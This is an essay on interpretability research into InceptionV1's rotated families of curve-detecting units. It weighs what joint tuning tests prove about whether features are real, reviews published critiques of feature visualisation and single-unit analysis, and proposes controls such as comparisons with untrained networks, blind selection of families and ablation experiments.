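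Even a complete theorem for ReLU networks would not directly explain InceptionV1's rotated families. These theorems assume that the network's whole function is equivariant, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier's is not. For example, rotating the input images by a quarter-turn raised AlexNet's error from 43% to 75%. The theorems therefore neither predict rotated copies in such a classifier nor rule them out.

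Left-right flips come much closer to meeting the premise, since they raised AlexNet's error by only one point. Bökman and Kahl found that averaging an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 with a flipped version of itself did less damage than averaging two separately trained networks. This fits the theory, but the theorems concern exact symmetry, so they don't establish how closely the layers of a nearly symmetric network must match.

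One could also apply the theorem to the first few layers alone, treating mixed3b as the output. If all of mixed3b's units exchanged responses exactly under quarter-turns, and the weights were identifiable, every layer below it would have to be equivariant too. The ten curve units don't show that the other 470 units behave this way. Conv2d0's Gabor filters also fit the conclusion poorly, because they are less regular than the curve units that depend on them.

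## Whether families of copies show that features are real

Researchers study these families partly because the field is divided over whether a network's units detect anything a person could name. *Zoom In* calls a feature meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property of the image that someone could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear, even if the response is noisy. According to the paper, many researchers regard it as almost trivial that such units exist. Others think that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns people can't perceive, and that researchers have misread the units that seemed to track objects.

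The dispute is harder to define because it lacks precise terms. A detector for a texture that nearly always accompanies an object behaves much like a detector for the object itself, and people struggle to state the difference. Curve units are a useful test case because they lie between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for ears, cars and faces, which many researchers doubt.

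### Seven arguments about curve units

*Zoom In* offers seven arguments that the curve units of mixed3b detect curves:

1. Images that researchers generate to excite a unit reliably show curves.
2. The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately tend to contain flawed or tilted ones.
3. Drawn curves excite a unit only near its expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners don't excite it strongly.
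4. Joint tuning: as photographs that excite one unit rotate, the other units respond in turn.
5. The weights leading into a unit amount to a readable procedure for detecting curves.
6. Later units that read from the curve units detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights that a person sets by hand, following that procedure, reproduce much of the units' behaviour.

Joint tuning is the only one of the seven arguments that depends on comparing members of the family. Olah and colleagues conclude from all seven that curves make these units respond, that different units prefer different angles, and that any other triggers, which they don't claim to rule out, are rare or have a weaker effect.

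### What rotation adds to the four claims

The researchers' four claims about the ten curve units rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | What rotated photographs add |
|---|---|---|
| Causality: curves themselves cause the response | generated images, including images of what excited the unit in each photograph | they exclude some alternatives, but not those that turn with the curve |
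| Generality: the unit responds to many sorts of curve | drawn curves that vary in radius, colour and fill | little, because rotation changes only the angle of each curve |
| Purity: the unit has no meaningful second function | hand-labelled photographs | little, because the chosen photographs may not contain the second trigger |
| Family: the ten units span all orientations | rotated photographs | direct support |

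Rotation also supports the claim that the units are copies of one another, which this list omits. *Zoom In* says only that joint tuning shows the units "detect rotated versions of the same thing", which does not establish what that thing is.

Still, the test narrows the possibilities, because each of the ten units responds only once per full turn. A detector of clocks, brightness, or a texture with no direction should keep responding as the photograph turns, and a detector of straight lines would respond twice. This counts against unit 379 being a clock detector, even though many of the photographs that most activate it show clocks. The remaining candidates are properties that repeat only after 360 degrees. These include curves, but also corners, shading that runs from light to dark, and an edge with small spikes along one side.

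### The inference, step by step

Suppose a researcher looks at pictures of what excites one unit and guesses that it detects curves bulging upward. Another unit in the layer seems to detect the same curve turned by 36 degrees. If both guesses are right, photographs that excite the first unit should excite the second after a 36-degree turn. The researcher rotates the photographs and the second unit responds. If the units detected unrelated things and the researcher had only imagined the curves in both sets of pictures, this match would be a coincidence, which becomes much less likely when a whole family of units matches in this way.

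How much less likely depends on the rival explanation. By Bayes' rule, a successful test multiplies the odds in favour of copies over a rival by

P(success if the units are copies) / P(success if the rival is true).

If the researcher's guesses were worthless and each unit's peak fell at a random angle, a peak would land within 15 degrees of the prediction one time in twelve, and all nine units would do so about once in five billion tries. This figure overstates the strength of the test, because even a mistaken researcher has probably noticed contours at roughly the right angles, so the peaks would not be random. If each unit instead had an even chance of passing, all nine would pass about once in 512 tries, so nine passes would still be good evidence of copying.

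The ten units might instead be perfect rotated copies that all detect something that usually accompanies curves. The test would be just as likely to succeed in that case as if the units detected curves, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and success doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Joint tuning is therefore strong evidence that the units don't resemble each other by chance, but it is no evidence against the possibility that we have misread them all in the same way.

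### The response of the neighbour

In a joint tuning plot, the evidence that a feature is real comes from the neighbouring unit's response. The drop in the first unit's own response is little evidence, because any unit that prefers an orientation stops responding when its picture turns far enough, whether it detects curves, upright dog heads or a jumble that nobody could describe.

Even that is weak evidence if the experimenter picks the neighbour after seeing the results. Mixed3b has 480 units. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of them respond to the rotated photographs and that their peaks fall at random angles. There is about a 94% chance that at least one unit peaks within 5 degrees of any given angle, and a slightly better than 50% chance that this holds for all ten angles of an evenly spaced family. An experimenter could thus assemble a convincing ring of bumps from units that have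 nothing else in common.

The curve family has a decent defence against the charge that its units were selected to match. Olah noticed the family before he began to draw tuning curves for it, so he does not seem to have used them to select its units. Drawn arcs provide a further check, because units matched only by their peak angles would not be expected to share a second property such as curvature.

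### Whatever accompanies a curve turns with it

A shared misreading is a practical concern. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, describe a single unit that looked like a shape detector and probably wasn't one. They showed AlexNet the drawings that Pasupathy and Connor had used on V4 cells, which were 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images. They then fitted each unit's responses with the same kind of model that had been used for the V4 cells, based on the curvature and angular position of a piece of boundary.

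In photographs, unit 113 of AlexNet's second convolutional layer was excited most by lines at a particular orientation and suppressed most by texture running roughly across them. A model fitted to the unit's responses to shapes instead indicated that it responds most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. The model's correlation with those responses was 0.78, and the eight shapes that excited the unit most all had such a point. They excited it because they contained long edges at the orientation that excited it in photographs.

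If that layer contained rotated copies of unit 113, they would pass a joint tuning test as a family of point detectors, even though unit 113 stops behaving like a point detector when the shapes move. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response stayed at 87% of its maximum, but its pattern of responses across the shapes had almost no correlation with the pattern at the centre. A true point detector might respond less to shapes away from its preferred position, but it should still prefer the same shapes.

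Drawings created the false impression in this example, so using drawn stimuli does not automatically solve the problem. The drawings must separate the proposed feature from others likely to appear with it. For the curve units, the series that changes gradually from corners to arcs separates curvature from straight edges, and plain drawn arcs separate it from shading and surrounding objects. The weights add an independent check, because they show that early curve units excite later ones along an arc. All these replies come from other arguments on the list of seven. Moving the drawn arcs around within the receptive field, as Pospisil and colleagues did with their shapes, would be an easy addition.

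### Families that people chose by eye

In their article on naturally occurring equivariance, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that finding families can take a lot of work "poring through neurons". This leaves plenty of room for selection. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that inspecting pictures invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can reinforce existing beliefs, like a Rorschach test.

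Selection weakens some conclusions more than others. If ten units pass a demanding test that they could have failed, they are copies, however people found them. But *Zoom In* also claims that units, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. It bases this claim on thousands of hours of studying individual units, and a family that people picked for its clarity can't show what is typical.

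Three results partly answer the concern that researchers hand-pick these families, since none depends on a person having first noticed a particular set of units. The network with built-in rotation learned recognisable curve, boundary and fur templates, as its designers had predicted, although they also judged the matches. Bökman and Kahl examined every first-layer filter in their mirror-symmetry experiment. Gorton's group crosscoder sorted features into clusters without using names for them, and many clusters corresponded to known families.

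### Copies with no simple description

The symmetry of photographs might produce copies of anything useful, including patterns that nobody can describe. A filter whose weights look like noise might still slightly improve classification. If small patches of photographs are about equally common at every angle, a rotated copy of that filter should help about as much, and training should be about as likely to find it. A network could therefore contain ten copies of such a pattern at evenly spaced angles, and their joint tuning plot could look just like the one for curves.

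On this account, copying reflects a regularity in the images, so it doesn't show that the feature is meaningful. I don't see how rotation alone could show that. The available reply also relies on other evidence, because someone has to state the feature in words and use that statement to predict responses to new stimuli or to write working weights, as researchers have done for curves.

A family whose shared feature people can't describe would still save work, because a researcher who had measured how one member responds would know roughly how the rest do. It would also be easy to overlook, since people who search by eye look for patterns they can name. To estimate how common such families are, researchers could cluster units automatically, ask people to describe each cluster from half of the images that excite it, and check whether the descriptions predict responses to the other half.

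### Criticism of generated images and single units

Much of the published criticism concerns the first of the seven arguments, the generated images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested such images in InceptionV1 itself. They generated images for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class, and checked whether these images activate the earlier layers the way photographs of the same class do. They set the similarity between two photographs of the same class to 1 and between photographs of different classes to 0. The generated images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

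Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images excite a unit most and least guarantees very little about its other responses, because two functions can share a maximum and minimum and differ almost everywhere else. Without strong assumptions about the unit, nobody can be sure even whether a new image will produce a response nearer the top or the bottom of its range. This is a worst-case result, and trained units may be more predictable. The researchers recommend using generated images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

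This criticism applies less to joint tuning, which uses photographs and records the whole rise and fall of a response, than to the causality claim, which rests partly on generated images. *Zoom In* argues that these images establish a causal link because the procedure adds everything in them in order to excite the unit. But a person still has to work out which part of an image matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested how well people can predict which of two images will excite an InceptionV1 unit more. The images were copies of one photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. Guessing would give 50%. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and those who saw generated images were right 68% of the time. Ordinary photographs and other kinds of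 reference image gave 66 to 67%, so the generated images had no substantial advantage. The units came from the 3×3 and pooling branches of nine layers, so they did not include the mixed3b curve units, which are in a 5×5 branch. Curves may well be easier to recognise than whatever excites the average unit.

Leavitt and Morcos object more generally to the focus on single units. They describe experiments in which networks trained with a penalty against class selectivity performed as well as networks trained without it, or even better. Class selectivity is the tendency of a unit to respond to some classes more than others. A conspicuous property of single units may therefore be unnecessary to the network. The result doesn't transfer directly to curve units, which respond to curves in objects of many classes, but it shows why finding a selective unit is not enough to establish that the network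 depends on it.

### Units or directions

Leavitt and Morcos recommend studying properties spread over many units. *Zoom In* is closer to this view than its examples suggest, since it defines features as directions and treats single units as a common special case. Later work on InceptionV1 has moved further toward this view, with Gorton's curve features in 2024 and the single curve manifold that Fel and colleagues proposed in 2026.

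Directions need controls as much as units do. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of several sizes, some trained and some with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models received similar scores to those from the trained models, both for interpretability and for how well they reconstructed the activations. An interpretable set of directions is therefore weak evidence that training put them there. The experiment used language models and automatic scoring, so it doesn't refute the case for curve features.

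*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this warning to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to social emotions. The paper describes several ways an explanation of a network can go wrong, two of which apply closely here. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same measurements equally well, which the paper calls non-identifiability, or researchers may measure one quantity and make a claim about another.

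Joint tuning measures whether units behave as copies of one another, so it can't prove that ten particular units are the true features, or basic parts, of the network. Ten separate detectors, many overlapping directions and one continuous loop of activations could all produce the same row of bumps in the tuning curves.

How much this matters depends on what one wants from an explanation. A realist about features wants to know which description matches the features the network actually has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model, to be judged by how well it supports prediction and control. By that standard, the ten-unit description works well for predicting responses to rotated arcs but less well in the gaps between units, where a pragmatist can use directions instead. More rotation experiments of the same kind won't answer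 the realist's question.

### Controls that would strengthen the inference

The most obvious comparison is with an untrained network. Researchers could search its mixed3b for the best set of ten units, using the same procedure as for the trained network, and measure how closely the tuning curves match. If they did this for 99 untrained networks and the trained one had the closest match, the p-value would be 1/100. The untrained networks have to be searched too, because ten units selected from 480 will match more closely than ten random ones.

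Researchers have tested untrained networks for related properties. In an untrained AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues found that only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the curvature model, and none reached the highest values seen in the trained network. When they shuffled each trained unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07. *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the deepest layers of trained networks were especially sensitive to the difference between straight and curved irregular shapes, while untrained networks were not. These experiments make it unlikely that architecture alone explains tuning for curves. However, they examine single units and whole layers, and don't test whether random networks contain sets of units that look like rotated families.

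*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, including partly trained networks and random orthogonal transformations of a layer's activations. A random transformation would help test whether the network's own units are special compared with other directions, because it replaces the 480 units with 480 mixtures of them while preserving all the distances between activation patterns. If the best family among the mixtures were as good as the original one, nothing would be special about the network's own units. If it were much worse, that would be some evidence that the units are the right objects to study.

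Blind selection would address the worry that families are chosen by eye. One group could propose families from generated images alone and write down each member's expected angle. A second group, without seeing those predictions, could then rotate photographs and record how every unit in the layer responds. Adding decoy families, made of similar-looking units from different proposed families, would show how often the test wrongly accepts a set. Gorton's clusters remove some human choice from proposing families, but they do not replace the test with rotated photographs.

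The remaining control tests whether the network uses the features. Leavitt and Morcos give curves as an example of what they consider a strong hypothesis: if the network relies on individual curve units, removing them should reduce accuracy on images with curves, such as round objects, in proportion to how selective each unit is. If it relies more on directions, removing a curve direction that mixes several units should reduce accuracy more than removing single units. Olah also removed a single unit, but it was the right-facing dog-head detector rather than a curve unit.

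A family allows a more specific prediction than the one Leavitt and Morcos propose. Removing the unit for upward curves should mostly harm recognition of objects the network identifies by those curves, and removing its neighbour should mostly harm recognition of objects identified by curves at the neighbour's angle. Overlap between tuning curves might hide the effect of removing one unit, so the experiment should also remove adjacent pairs. If the harm shifted as predicted, the result would link the copies to how the network uses them, which rotating photographs and recording responses cannot do.
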